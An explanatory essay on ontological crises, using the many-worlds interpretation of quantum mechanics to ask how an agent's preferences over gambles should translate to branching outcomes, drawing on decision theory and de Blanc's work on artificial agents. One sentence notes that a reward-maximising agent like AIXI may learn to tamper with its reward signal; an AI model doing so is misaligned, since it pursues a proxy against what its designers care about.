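# Many-worlds branching as an ontological crisis for preferences over uncertain outcomes

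## The two models: one outcome or many branches

An ontological crisis is the problem an agent (a person or a machine) faces when its goals are defined in terms of a model of the world it no longer believes. Someone whose only aim was to please a god faces this crisis if they lose their faith, because they still have the aim but no longer believe there is a god to please.

Quantum mechanics can cause a less familiar crisis. When most people plan, they assume that an uncertain event will have one result. A coin lands heads or tails, and a bet on it wins or loses. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which grew out of work the American physicist Hugh Everett III published in 1957, that assumption fails for quantum measurements. Every possible result happens, each in its own part of reality with its own copy of the person who made the measurement.

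Suppose an agent can receive £0, £40 or £100, and prefers more money to less. Act A gives it £40 for certain. Act B gives it £100 or £0 with equal probability, depending on the result of a quantum measurement. While the agent believes that a measurement has a single result, B is an ordinary bet, and the agent already has preferences about such bets. Once it believes in many worlds, B leaves one successor with £100 and another with nothing, which its earlier preferences did not cover.

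### Ranking outcomes and ranking gambles

The old model comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices should fit together. Its simplest part is a ranking of outcomes that are certain to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with two conditions on this ranking. Under Completeness, the agent can compare any two outcomes. Under Transitivity, if it likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then it likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. The usual defence of Transitivity is the "money pump" argument. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff will swap an Amsterdam ticket for a Bangkok one, swap that for a Cardiff one, and then pay a fee to get the Amsterdam ticket back. She has lost the fee and holds her original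 ticket, so the same trades can be repeated.

If there are finitely many outcomes and the ranking meets both conditions, we can assign each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. These numbers form an ordinal utility function, and only their order carries information. For the three sums of money, 0, 1 and 3 work, and so do 0, 2 and 3. But the choice of numbers matters when we evaluate a bet by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With 0, 1 and 3, act B has an expected utility of 1.5 and act A has 1, so B ranks higher. With 0, 2 and 3, B still has 1.5 but A has 2, so A ranks higher. Both sets of numbers fit the same ranking of money, so that ranking doesn't determine the choice between A and B.

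Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used an agent's ranking of gambles to measure how far apart outcomes stand in its preferences. A gamble assigns probabilities to a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would get 4, which is also three quarters of the way up. This kind of scale is called cardinal utility. Its zero and unit are free choices, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not.

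The construction takes it for granted that a gamble is worth its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did without that assumption by starting from the ranking of gambles itself. To Completeness and Transitivity they added two axioms:

- **Continuity.** If the agent ranks three options as worst, middle and best, then some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
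- **Independence.** If one option is at least as good as another, and someone mixes each of them in the same proportion with the same third option, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders the gambles by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

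The money example shows why this works. Suppose the agent is indifferent between £40 for sure and a 0.6 chance of £100 with £0 otherwise. Now suppose it is offered a gamble with a 0.3 chance of £100, a 0.5 chance of £40 and a 0.2 chance of £0. By Independence, it is indifferent to replacing the £40 with the 0.6 chance of £100. The whole gamble is then worth the same as a 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 chance of £100, assuming that a lottery with lottery tickets as prizes is worth the same as a plain lottery with the same overall probabilities. Any gamble over the three sums reduces in this way to a single chance of £100, and that chance is its expected utility when £0 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1. So this agent chooses A, at 0.6, over B, at 0.5. A bolder agent with the same preferences over definite outcomes, whose utility is proportional to the money, gives £40 a utility of 0.4 and chooses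 B.

Both added axioms have critics. Many people reject Continuity when the worst option is death and the best is ten dollars, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people will risk crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has a harder problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. In a draw of 100 tickets, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many of the same people prefer 33 tickets at $2,500 to 34 tickets at $2,400. The only change is to a prize that the two options share, which should make no difference according to Independence. No utility function makes both preferences maximise expected utility, yet many people who hold them see nothing to correct.

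Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences instead. He defined an act as an assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world ("rain", "no rain"), and gave axioms on preferences among acts from which both a probability function and a utility function follow. For example, someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails shows that they think heads more likely. Both theories assume that only one of the possible outcomes happens, which seems so natural that neither emphasizes it. One state is actual, or one ticket is drawn from the drum, and nobody gets the other prizes.

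### A measurement without a single result

The new model needs a little quantum mechanics. An electron has a property called spin, and a measurement of spin along any chosen direction gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a combination of the two, in which each has a number called its amplitude. One such state is

√0.7 |up⟩ + √0.3 |down⟩

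where the amplitudes are about 0.84 and 0.55. Their squares are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1. A superposition is more than ignorance about whether the electron is really up or really down. An electron with equal amplitudes for up and down along a vertical axis can be certain to give "up" along a horizontal one, whereas an electron that was secretly up or secretly down along the vertical axis would give a mixed record along the horizontal.

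Textbooks then apply two rules. Between measurements, the state changes smoothly and deterministically, according to the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement, the state "collapses" at random to a single result, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude (the Born rule). A laboratory that measures a thousand electrons in the state above should get "up" about 700 times. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, recount Everett's complaint that the two rules are incompatible, and that nobody can apply the collapse rule to the whole universe because no observer stands outside it to measure it.

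Everett kept the Schrödinger equation and dropped the collapse. The measuring device and the experimenter are then physical systems like any other, and a measurement is an interaction that ties their states to the state of the electron. After it the total state is

√0.7 |up⟩ |device shows "up"⟩ |experimenter sees "up"⟩ + √0.3 |down⟩ |device shows "down"⟩ |experimenter sees "down"⟩

Nothing in the equation deletes either line. Each contains an experimenter with one definite result and no sense of having split.

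The modern reason for treating these two terms as two worlds is decoherence. The parts of a superposition can normally affect one another, and this interference is the evidence that superpositions exist. But light scatters off the device in a way that depends on where its pointer stands, so the surroundings soon carry a trace of the result, and interference between the "up" part and the "down" part becomes far too small to notice. From then on, each part develops as if the other were not there. Decoherence follows from the Schrödinger equation applied to the device together with its environment, so it needs no new law.

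Decoherence also helps with what Everettians, the supporters of Everett's view, call the preferred basis problem. A quantum state has no built-in division into parts, and one can write the same state as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, the horizontal "up" just mentioned is a single term or a sum of two, depending on the axis. If every way of writing the state gave its own set of worlds, talk of worlds would be empty. Decoherence singles out a division close to one by position, because physical interactions depend on where things are. That gives a world with the pointer at "up" and a world with the pointer at "down", rather than two worlds that each contain a blend. Blackshaw and Franklin acknowledge that this argument remains heuristic for a system as large as a cat, since nobody can carry out the calculation.

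A branch is a part of the universal quantum state that behaves like a separate, nearly classical world. Branches are patterns in the state, not extra items in the fundamental physics, and they are real in the way tigers are real even though tigers do not appear in the basic equations. The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, and the weights of all the branches sum to 1. In the example, the "up" branch has weight 0.7 and the "down" branch 0.3. If the experimenter then measures a second electron prepared in the same state as the first, each branch divides again and the weights multiply: 0.49 for up twice, 0.21 for up then down, 0.21 for down then up, and 0.09 for down twice.

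The numbers are the same as in the textbook model, but they mean something different. In the textbook model, 0.7 is the chance that the result will be "up". In the many-worlds model, both results are certain to happen, "up" on one branch and "down" on another, and an experimenter who knows the state knows this in advance. For an Everettian agent, the Born rule becomes the rule that branches matter in proportion to their weight. Everettians disagree about whether these weights should also be called probabilities.

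In the branching model, act A from the money example gives £40 on every branch, so it still yields a definite outcome. Act B is a branching act, meaning that it gives different outcomes on different branches. It gives £100 on branches with a total weight of 0.5 and £0 on branches with the other 0.5. If B's payment depended on the electron above, with £100 for "up", the weights would be 0.7 for £100 and 0.3 for £0.

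### How many physicists believe it

Many-worlds is a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey by the journal *Nature*, which wrote to more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 replies. Of the respondents, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the pragmatic approach that most students learn, in which measurement simply puts a quantum object into a definite state. Another 15% favoured many-worlds, and 17% chose views on which the quantum state describes only information. A further 7% chose Bohmian mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that have definite positions, and about 4% chose theories in which the quantum state collapses spontaneously. Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest called it adequate or useful.

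Experiments have not settled the matter because the interpretations broadly predict the same results, so the debate is about the drawbacks of each view. Supporters of many-worlds say that it takes the equations at face value and adds nothing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that a theory containing only a wavefunction has no localised objects, and so cannot explain the ordinary things that physics is meant to explain. The other standing objection concerns probability. Blackshaw and Franklin say this subject is strongly contested even among supporters, who have offered several solutions that may or may not be compatible with one another.

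The crisis can arise without any of this being resolved. It affects any agent that formed preferences before coming to accept many-worlds, whether or not many-worlds is true. Even an agent that gives the view only a modest chance needs some idea of what it would want if many-worlds were true.

### De Blanc's agent and the extra cell

The term "ontological crisis" and the standard statement of the problem come from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the model with which an agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions. Programmers write the agent's goal as a utility function on the states of that model because they understand those states. If the agent later replaces the model with a better one, the utility function may have no meaning in the new model, and the agent then cannot plan until it has translated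 its goal.

His example is an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to define in terms of atoms. Then the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent still has a utility function, but it applies to things missing from its model of the world.

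One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc thinks this is a poor solution, because the designers care about the world and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to tamper with. It also would not avoid the problem for an agent that adopts many-worlds, because the agent's sensory inputs would branch along with everything else, and different successors would receive different rewards.

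De Blanc builds a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old, so that the agent can evaluate a new state by applying its old utility function U to the corresponding old state. If the map is uncertain, it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old ones. To choose φ, he also looks for a map from old states to new, and asks that the pair make each model a good simulator of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for the agent's observations as well as its resulting state. He adds up the mismatches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and has a computer search for the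 pair of maps with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The best pair of maps from ten runs of the search sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second cell, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell, which has no counterpart, goes to the old second or third cell with a probability of about one half each. Under the translated goal, the right-hand cell has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would say it should.

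The example is tiny, and it succeeds largely because the goal lies at an end of the corridor, where the agent's senses identify the cell outright. Translating the middle cell of the new corridor into the old model and back returns the same cell with a probability of only 0.276, and one of its neighbours the rest of the time. An agent whose goal had been to stand in the old second cell would have ended up with a goal spread over two cells, with a value of about a half for the middle one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defines it only for models with a finite list of states, and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ones. He also does not return to the temperature-keeper, and a corridor in which the agent always stands in exactly one cell is a poor guide to a world in which all the results of a measurement occur.

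The money agent's difficulty also differs from the temperature-keeper's. The temperature-keeper's new model no longer contains atoms, whereas many-worlds still contains sums of money. On each branch a successor has £0, £40 or £100, and the old ranking of those sums still makes sense there. The new model drops the assumption that only one of them will come about.

### The "ontology problem" in 2010

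People had connected the two subjects before de Blanc's paper. In February 2010, a thread on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality and artificial intelligence, discussed what participants called the "ontology problem". One participant traced it to his own August 2008 blog post and credited de Blanc with arriving at it independently. Another thought the problem never caused trouble in practice, because people's values rest on whatever obvious thing first gave them the concept, and that thing survives a change of theory.

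A reply offered many-worlds quantum mechanics as a counterexample. It argued that many people base their values on subjective anticipation, the expectation of having one particular future experience and not another, and that this concept breaks down in theories such as many-worlds, where reality contains many versions of a person. The writer found this extremely problematic and admitted that he simply ignored it in daily life. A second participant agreed that many-worlds was a good example of the ontology problem, but thought that technology for copying minds would illustrate it better.

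They disagreed about the remedy. One proposal was to extend one's preferences to every possible mathematical structure, so that they would already cover anything physics might discover. This required weights, since some structures would have to count for more than others. An opponent took the weights to express how real each part of reality is, and found it extremely ugly that an agent could choose them. He objected that a religious believer could count only the worlds that contain a god as highly real, and would then be right to pray. The proposer agreed that weights of that kind were ugly, and suggested that the weights instead measure how much one cares about each part of reality.

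In a further comment, one writer tried to identify what had failed, suggesting that many moral intuitions rely on an object on a person's mental map that might be labelled "me in the future". These intuitions lead to sensible choices only while the person knows where that object is, and when there are several future copies, nothing in the world matches the label. His evidence was a thought experiment about a teleporter that builds a copy at the destination and destroys the original after a delay. A traveller will happily sign up beforehand, but the original will start to complain while waiting to be destroyed.

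## Stating what the new ranking must preserve

After the money agent accepts many-worlds, it still knows which sum it would prefer on any single branch. It now also needs to rank branching acts such as B, and it would like to derive that ranking from preferences it already has. How much of it the agent can derive depends on how much it had ranked before accepting many-worlds.

### Two conditions

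The agent may have ranked only definite outcomes, with £100 over £40 over £0, or it may also have ranked gambles, such as £40 for certain against an even chance of £100 or nothing. In either case, the new ranking has to cover every branching act. We can describe each act by the weights it gives to £100, £40 and £0, in that order, which makes A (0, 1, 0) and B (0.5, 0, 0.5). This ignores other features of the branches that some people think matter, such as how many there are.

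Agreement on definite outcomes applies to acts that have the same result on every branch. The new ranking must order these acts as the old ranking ordered their results, so an agent that preferred £100 to £40 must prefer £100 on every branch to £40 on every branch.

Agreement on gambles is a condition on all branching acts. The new ranking must order them exactly as the old one ordered gambles whose probabilities equal the weights. If act f has weights w(f) and act g has weights w(g), then

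f is at least as good as g in the new ranking if and only if w(f), read as probabilities, was at least as good as w(g) in the old one.

A ranking that meets this condition also meets agreement on definite outcomes, because £40 on every branch corresponds to a gamble that pays £40 with probability 1, but the reverse doesn't hold. An agent that has ranked only the three sums can't apply agreement on gambles, since it has no ranking of gambles to agree with.

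If an agent has a complete ranking of gambles, this condition determines the whole new ranking, because every branching act corresponds to exactly one gamble. If the old ranking satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the new one orders acts by expected utility, with weights in place of probabilities. The cautious agent described earlier, for whom £40 has a utility of 0.6, will choose A. But to adopt the condition, the agent must already accept two claims that are far from obvious, namely that weights can play the role of probabilities and that a world containing both results should count the same as a world containing one of them at random.

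### How little a ranking of outcomes settles

Suppose the agent has ranked only the three sums. It could value a branching act by its expected utility, using the weights, or by its worst branch alone, or by its best branch alone. When all the branches are alike, the worst, the best and the average are the same, so all three rules rank £100 on every branch above £40 on every branch, and that above £0 on every branch. They therefore all satisfy agreement on definite outcomes, but they don't all rank A and B the same way.

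| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Weight on £100 at which the agent gives up A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst branch only | £40 | £0 | A | Only at 1 |
| Expected utility, £40 worth 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A | Above 0.6 |
| Expected utility, £40 worth 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | B | Above 0.4 |
| Best branch only | £40 | £100 | B | Anything above 0 |

The last column covers other acts like B, which pay £100 on some branches and nothing on the rest. It gives the weight the £100 branches need for the agent to prefer such an act to a certain £40. This number summarizes the disagreement, and any value from 0 to 1 is compatible with preferring £100 to £40 and £40 to £0.

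Economists have studied a version of this problem without weights. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how someone who prefers x to y should rank the sets {x}, {y} and {x, y}. They call a ranking of sets an extension if it ranks one-member sets in the same order as their members, which is the same idea as agreement on definite outcomes. If chance picks one member of the set, anyone who maximises expected utility ranks {x, y} between {x} and {y}. Someone who goes by the worst case ranks {x, y} level with {y}, and someone who goes by the best case ranks it level with {x}.

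They also consider cases in which the person gets everything in the set. If x and y are both desirable, having both may be better than having x alone, and if both are undesirable, having both may be worse than having y alone. These rankings are extensions too. Branching is hard to classify because each successor of the agent gets a single sum, as with chance, but every sum is received by some successor, as when the person gets the whole set. An agent that treated branches like a collection might prefer £100 on half the weight and £40 on the other half to £100 everywhere, because the first act produces a greater variety of good results. That preference looks perverse, since choosing £100 everywhere leaves no successor worse off and some better off, but it doesn't violate agreement on definite outcomes.

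We can rule it out by also assuming that moving weight from a worse outcome to a better one never makes an act worse. The agent can then use stochastic dominance, the usual way to compare lotteries when we know only how a person ranks the prizes. One act dominates another if, for each outcome, it gives at least as much weight to results that are at least as good. An act that gives £100 on half the weight and £40 on the other half dominates A, and an act that gives £100 on every branch dominates both. But B puts more weight on £100 than A does (0.5 against 0), while A puts more weight on £40 or better (1 against 0.5), so neither dominates the other.

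Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, explains why dominance is the natural place to stop. One lottery dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the ranking of prizes, so the ranking alone doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Aziz writes about voting, but notes that the numbers in a lottery need not be chances. They could be the shares of a radio station's airtime given to different kinds of music, all of which are broadcast. The mathematics of dominance therefore applies to branch weights whether or not they are probabilities.

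Some rules go beyond dominance without using the sizes of the gaps between prizes. One that Aziz discusses compares the probability of the best prize first, and moves to the next prize only if there is a tie. It would pick B over A, and would still do so if B had only a 0.01 weight on £100. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) uses a rule that favours whichever lottery is more likely to give the better prize when one prize is drawn from each. A gives the better prize half the time and the worse prize half the time, so this rule makes the agent indifferent. With more prizes, this second rule can rank lotteries in a circle, which exposes anyone who follows it to the money pump.

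### Utility as an operator

An Everettian could instead state the agent's goals directly in quantum terms. Physicists represent a measurable quantity, such as energy, by a self-adjoint operator. For a finite list of outcomes, this is a square matrix whose diagonal entries are real and whose other entries are each the complex conjugate of their mirror image across the diagonal. The operator and the quantum state together give an average called the expectation. An AI alignment researcher has suggested that utility could be such an operator, and that the agent would act to maximize its expectation. The agent would then value the quantum state as a whole and would not need a probability distribution over what it will observe.

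Take just two outcomes, with utilities u₁ and u₂ on the diagonal and the same real number c in the other two places. If the state has real amplitudes a and b for the two outcomes, the expectation is

a²u₁ + b²u₂ + 2abc

The first two terms are the expected utility, with the squared amplitudes as weights. The last term depends on the amplitudes themselves, including their signs, and assigns a value to interference between the two outcomes.

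Suppose the outcomes are £100 and £0, with utilities of 1 and 0, and c is 0.2. If both amplitudes are √0.5, the state is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If one is −√0.5 instead, the weights are still 0.5 each, but the state is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The cautious agent, which values £40 at 0.6, would give up A for the first state but not for the second. Both states correspond to the same gamble in the old model, so the agent could not have worked out c from its earlier preferences.

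Decoherence makes most of this harmless. When the surroundings pick up a trace of the result, the interference term is multiplied by a number s, the overlap between the two resulting states of the surroundings. This overlap starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the traces become easier to tell apart. At s = 0.01, the state that was worth 0.7 is worth 0.502, and once decoherence is complete it is worth 0.5, its expected utility. Nobody has ever held £100 and £0 in a superposition that could still interfere, so the value of c makes no practical difference to a choice like B. This holds only if the operator covers the money alone. An operator on the state of the whole universe could include entries that link one branch to another, and decoherence would not remove those.

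With c at 0.2, the agent's favourite state is a superposition with a weight of about 0.96 on £100, worth roughly 1.04, rather than £100 for certain. This agent still prefers £100 everywhere to £0 everywhere, so it meets agreement on definite outcomes.

The operator form also assumes the Born rule, because taking an expectation involves squaring the amplitudes. La Mura makes this assumption explicit in *Projective Expected Utility* (2008), which borrows the mathematics of quantum mechanics to build a theory of ordinary choice that can accommodate Allais's preferences. He describes a lottery by the square roots of its probabilities, as though they were amplitudes. His first axiom, "Born's Rule", requires that there be some set of basic, mutually exclusive outcomes such that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give these outcomes the same squared amplitudes. He then adds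 versions of Continuity and Independence, and proves that a ranking meets all three axioms exactly when it has the operator form. If the operator's off-diagonal entries are all zero, this is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise each of those entries is the premium or discount that the person places on an even mixture of two outcomes, compared with the average of the two. He notes that the proof extends to complex amplitudes, and so to decisions about real quantum states.

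La Mura gives an example with Allais's preferences, using prizes of $4,000, $3,000 and $0. Many people prefer a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000, but also prefer $3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, which violates Independence. He gives the prizes utilities of 13, 10 and 0, and puts −1 in the entries that link $0 to each of the other prizes. The first pair of lotteries then has values of 1.8 and about 1.63, and the second pair has values of 10 and 9.6, so the preferred lottery has the higher value in each pair.

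Now suppose an Everettian reads this grid as a real operator on the prizes, and the prizes depend on quantum measurements. Decoherence removes the −1 entries. The values for the first pair become 2.6 and 2.5. In the second pair, the certain $3,000 now has a value of 10 and the chance of $4,000 has a value of 10.4, so the person takes the chance. For results that have fully decohered, an operator on the prizes can produce only expected utility. An agent whose old ranking of gambles followed Allais's pattern therefore could not write that ranking in this form without breaking agreement on gambles.

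The researcher who suggested the operator form also pointed out its main drawback. An agent that didn't start out knowing quantum mechanics has to translate its values into an operator, and that translation is itself an ontological crisis. For three sums of money, an operator has three real numbers on the diagonal and three independent complex numbers off it. Preferences over gambles fix the diagonal, apart from the free choice of zero and unit. Preferences over the sums alone fix only the order of the diagonal entries. Neither kind of preference constrains the off-diagonal numbers.

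Giving £100 a single place in the grid is also a simplification, because a vast number of quantum states contain an agent with £100, and the agent needs to know which ones they are. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies a general form of this problem. It considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about what can be observed but explain them by different hidden quantities, and it gives conditions under which one agent's hidden quantities are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. It also proves that, without further constraints, no more general conditions would suffice, and that the results survive small errors. A result like this might let the agent recognise £100 in the new physics, but the agent would still need a way to rank an act that puts £100 on some branches and nothing on others.

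### Why de Blanc's search does not apply

A move to quantum physics was the example that motivated de Blanc's method, but the same researcher thinks the method can't find the missing translation, because the quantum model is not a Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. De Blanc's models are of this general kind, with a finite list of hidden states and a table of probabilities for each action.

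A table of probabilities for moving between "up" and "down" can't reproduce how an electron's spin behaves. If the spin starts "up" along the vertical axis and a magnetic pulse rotates it by a quarter turn, a vertical measurement would give "up" half the time. If nobody measures it and a second pulse rotates it by another quarter turn, a vertical measurement is certain to give "down". But if the table takes "up" to each result with probability 0.5 after one pulse, the probability of "down" after two pulses is at most 0.75, whatever probabilities the table assigns to an electron that starts "down". Quantum mechanics can make "down" certain because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and cancel out.

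We could treat the entire quantum state as a single state of the model, which would then change predictably from step to step. But de Blanc's search also needs the probability of each observation in each state, and after a measurement in many-worlds, the agent's successors between them make all the observations. We could enter the branch weights as the missing probabilities and list only decohered results. The search would probably translate the resulting Markov decision process without trouble, but it would be the old model again, with one result chosen by chance, and we would have avoided the question of what to do about branching.

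In his translation, de Blanc values a new state by averaging the utilities of the old states it might correspond to, so a new state can never be better than the best of those old states or worse than the worst. If we mapped a branched state to the outcomes on its branches, the agent could neither value nor dislike variety across branches for its own sake. That indifference may be right, but it would come from the form of the translation. The method also requires numerical utilities. An agent that knows only that it prefers £100 to £40 to £0 would have to choose utilities first, and that choice would already decide between A and B.

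### Why keep the old ranking at all

The simplest reason for the new ranking to agree with the old one on gambles is that the agent has learned something about physics and nothing about what is good. If many-worlds is true, it was always true, and every quantum bet the agent has ranked was a branching act. If the rankings agree, the agent keeps making the same choices about the same physical acts.

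This is also roughly what people do. Nearly everyone who accepts quantum mechanics keeps their everyday picture of the world and the preferences that go with it, rather than rewriting their goals in terms of quantum states. They use the new formulas only where they need better predictions. An artificial agent's designers would have a further reason for caution, since they chose its goal and would not want a discovery in physics to change it in ways they hadn't foreseen.

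On the other hand, the agent ranked its gambles believing that only one result would happen, and its preferences may have depended on that belief. Suppose you approve a scheme because you believe it tosses a coin to decide whether every household on your street gets £100 or nothing. You then learn that it always pays one side of the street and never the other. A household picked at random has the same odds as before, but you might reasonably want to reconsider. *Ethics in Many Worlds* starts from a similar concern that if a person is constantly splitting into an enormous number of people, it seems this should sometimes affect what that person ought to do.

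Requiring the new ranking to agree with the old one on gambles would also preserve the old ranking's mistakes. If someone's preferences among gambles are circular, their preferences among branching acts will be too. They may want to repair the preferences before translating them, but it isn't obvious how. The pseudonymous writer niplav, who connects this problem to ontological crises, considered several criteria for making inconsistent preferences consistent and found that two of them were incompatible.

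The case for keeping the agent's ranking of definite outcomes is stronger. When an outcome happens on every branch, all the agent's successors get the same outcome, so the ranking never depended on the assumption that failed. An agent that preferred £100 to £40 and now prefers £40 on every branch to £100 on every branch has changed its goal, and it would need a reason other than branching to do so.

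### Passing the test

A translation that violates agreement on definite outcomes is wrong unless the agent has a separate reason to change its goal. One that satisfies this condition could still be wrong, as the perverse taste for variety showed. De Blanc's test was looser, since he judged the translated goal in the corridor by intuition. He even allowed that, with some stretching, stopping one cell short of the right-hand end might make sense, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

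In 2013 a critic of de Blanc's paper argued that a translated utility function can "type-check", in the sense that it gives every state of the new model a value, and still fail to be what the agent wants. In the example, a robot believes it lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. It values each position at its number, so it wants to reach the far end. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position is a block of ten new ones. If each new position takes the value of its old block, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9. The robot gains a full point by stepping from 89 to 90 and nothing by continuing to the end. The critic compared this to aliasing, the jagged effect that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely. The robot presumably wants a value that rises steadily, such as the position number divided by ten.

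De Blanc's map can assign a new state a mixture of old ones, as it did for the middle cell of the corridor, so the translated values need not jump. But the agent still has no guarantee that the resulting mixture reflects what it cares about.

The critic's remedy was to consider many possible utility functions for the new model, keep those whose average over each block equals the block's old value, and have the robot choose the one it thought most plausible beforehand. Averaging alone isn't enough, because very different functions can match everything the robot used to want. The staircase meets the requirement, and so does the steady rise if we subtract 0.45 from every value, which doesn't affect any choice. So does a function that rises from block to block but falls within each block, so that position 90 is worth 9.45 and position 99 only 8.55. A robot with that function would stop at 90.

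To choose between them, the robot needs preferences about utility functions, which the critic called meta-preferences. He suggested favouring functions that are smooth (states one step apart have similar values), respect the symmetries of the robot's world, and can be calculated by a short, fast computer program. He admitted that naming these preferences doesn't tell anyone how to construct them, and thought that the robot's designers would have to supply them along with its original goal. He doubted that his own were adequate, writing that evolution had given him a liking for sugar and a fear of spiders but no satisfactory way to apply them to wavefunctions.

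The money agent could use a preference for smoothness, meaning that a small change in weight should make only a small difference to value. This rules out the best-branch rule, under which an act that pays nothing on every branch jumps to the value of £100 as soon as the tiniest weight goes to £100. It also rules out the worst-branch rule, under which an act that pays £100 on every branch drops to the value of £0 as soon as the tiniest weight goes to £0. Expected utility satisfies the preference whether £40 is worth 0.6 or 0.4, so an agent that has never ranked gambles still can't choose between A and B.

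## Deciding whether branching is a kind of uncertainty

Agreement on gambles makes sense only if a branching act resembles a gamble in the respects that mattered when the agent formed its preferences. One obvious difference is that a bettor doesn't know how the bet will turn out, while an agent that accepts many-worlds and knows the quantum state has no such doubt about B.

### Three questions about probability

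Philosophers of physics usually treat this difficulty as a problem about probability. Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse. The coherence question is whether it makes sense to give a result any probability other than 0 or 1 when every result happens. The quantitative question is why the probabilities, if they make sense, should equal the weights. The evidential question is whether the statistics that led physicists to accept quantum mechanics still support it if every sequence of results occurs on some branch. The evidential question affects whether the agent should have accepted many-worlds, and it belongs with the tests of the finished translation.

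The coherence question is whether probability makes sense for branching. If it doesn't, the agent's old ranking of gambles has no bearing on B. If it does, the quantitative question is which gamble B corresponds to. Suppose B pays £100 only on "up", which has weight 0.7, while "down" has weight 0.3. If the probabilities equal the weights, the cautious agent, for whom £40 has a utility of 0.6, gives up A for a 0.7 chance of £100. If the two results are equally probable, it keeps A.

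The coherence question looks hard because of a principle that the philosopher Zhonghao Lu calls Ignorance, in a paper collected in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Vaidman, 2024). The principle is that in a deterministic universe, an event can have a meaningful probability only if we are ignorant of some facts about it. In classical physics, the present state of the atmosphere settles whether it will rain tomorrow, but we can't tell which of many similar states is the actual one, so we can speak of a 30% chance of rain. But an Everettian who knows the quantum state doesn't seem to be ignorant of any facts about what will happen.

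The old ranking also covered gambles whose results the agent would never see. Suppose Alice is writing a will. She can leave her daughter £40, or have her lawyer make a quantum measurement after her death and give the daughter £100 or nothing, depending on the result. Before she accepted many-worlds, she could rank these options as easily as A and B. An account of branching that covers only what Alice will see would give her no guidance about the will.

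### Not knowing what you will see

The most direct way to save the old ranking is to argue that Alice is uncertain after all. The philosopher of physics Simon Saunders argued this by elimination in 1998. Alice is about to measure an electron's spin, and she knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down". She can't expect to see nothing, because having two successors doesn't amount to dying. She can't expect to see both results, because the two successors don't share a mind and neither will see both. Saunders concluded that she should expect to see one result or the other, without knowing which. David Wallace, another philosopher of physics, used this idea to justify applying decision theory to branching.

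Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, replies that Saunders left out an option. She and Saunders agree that being the same person over time consists in the right kind of physical and psychological connection, and that no further fact, such as the path of a soul, singles out one successor. Both successors have that connection to Alice, so she can be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down", without expecting to see the two together.

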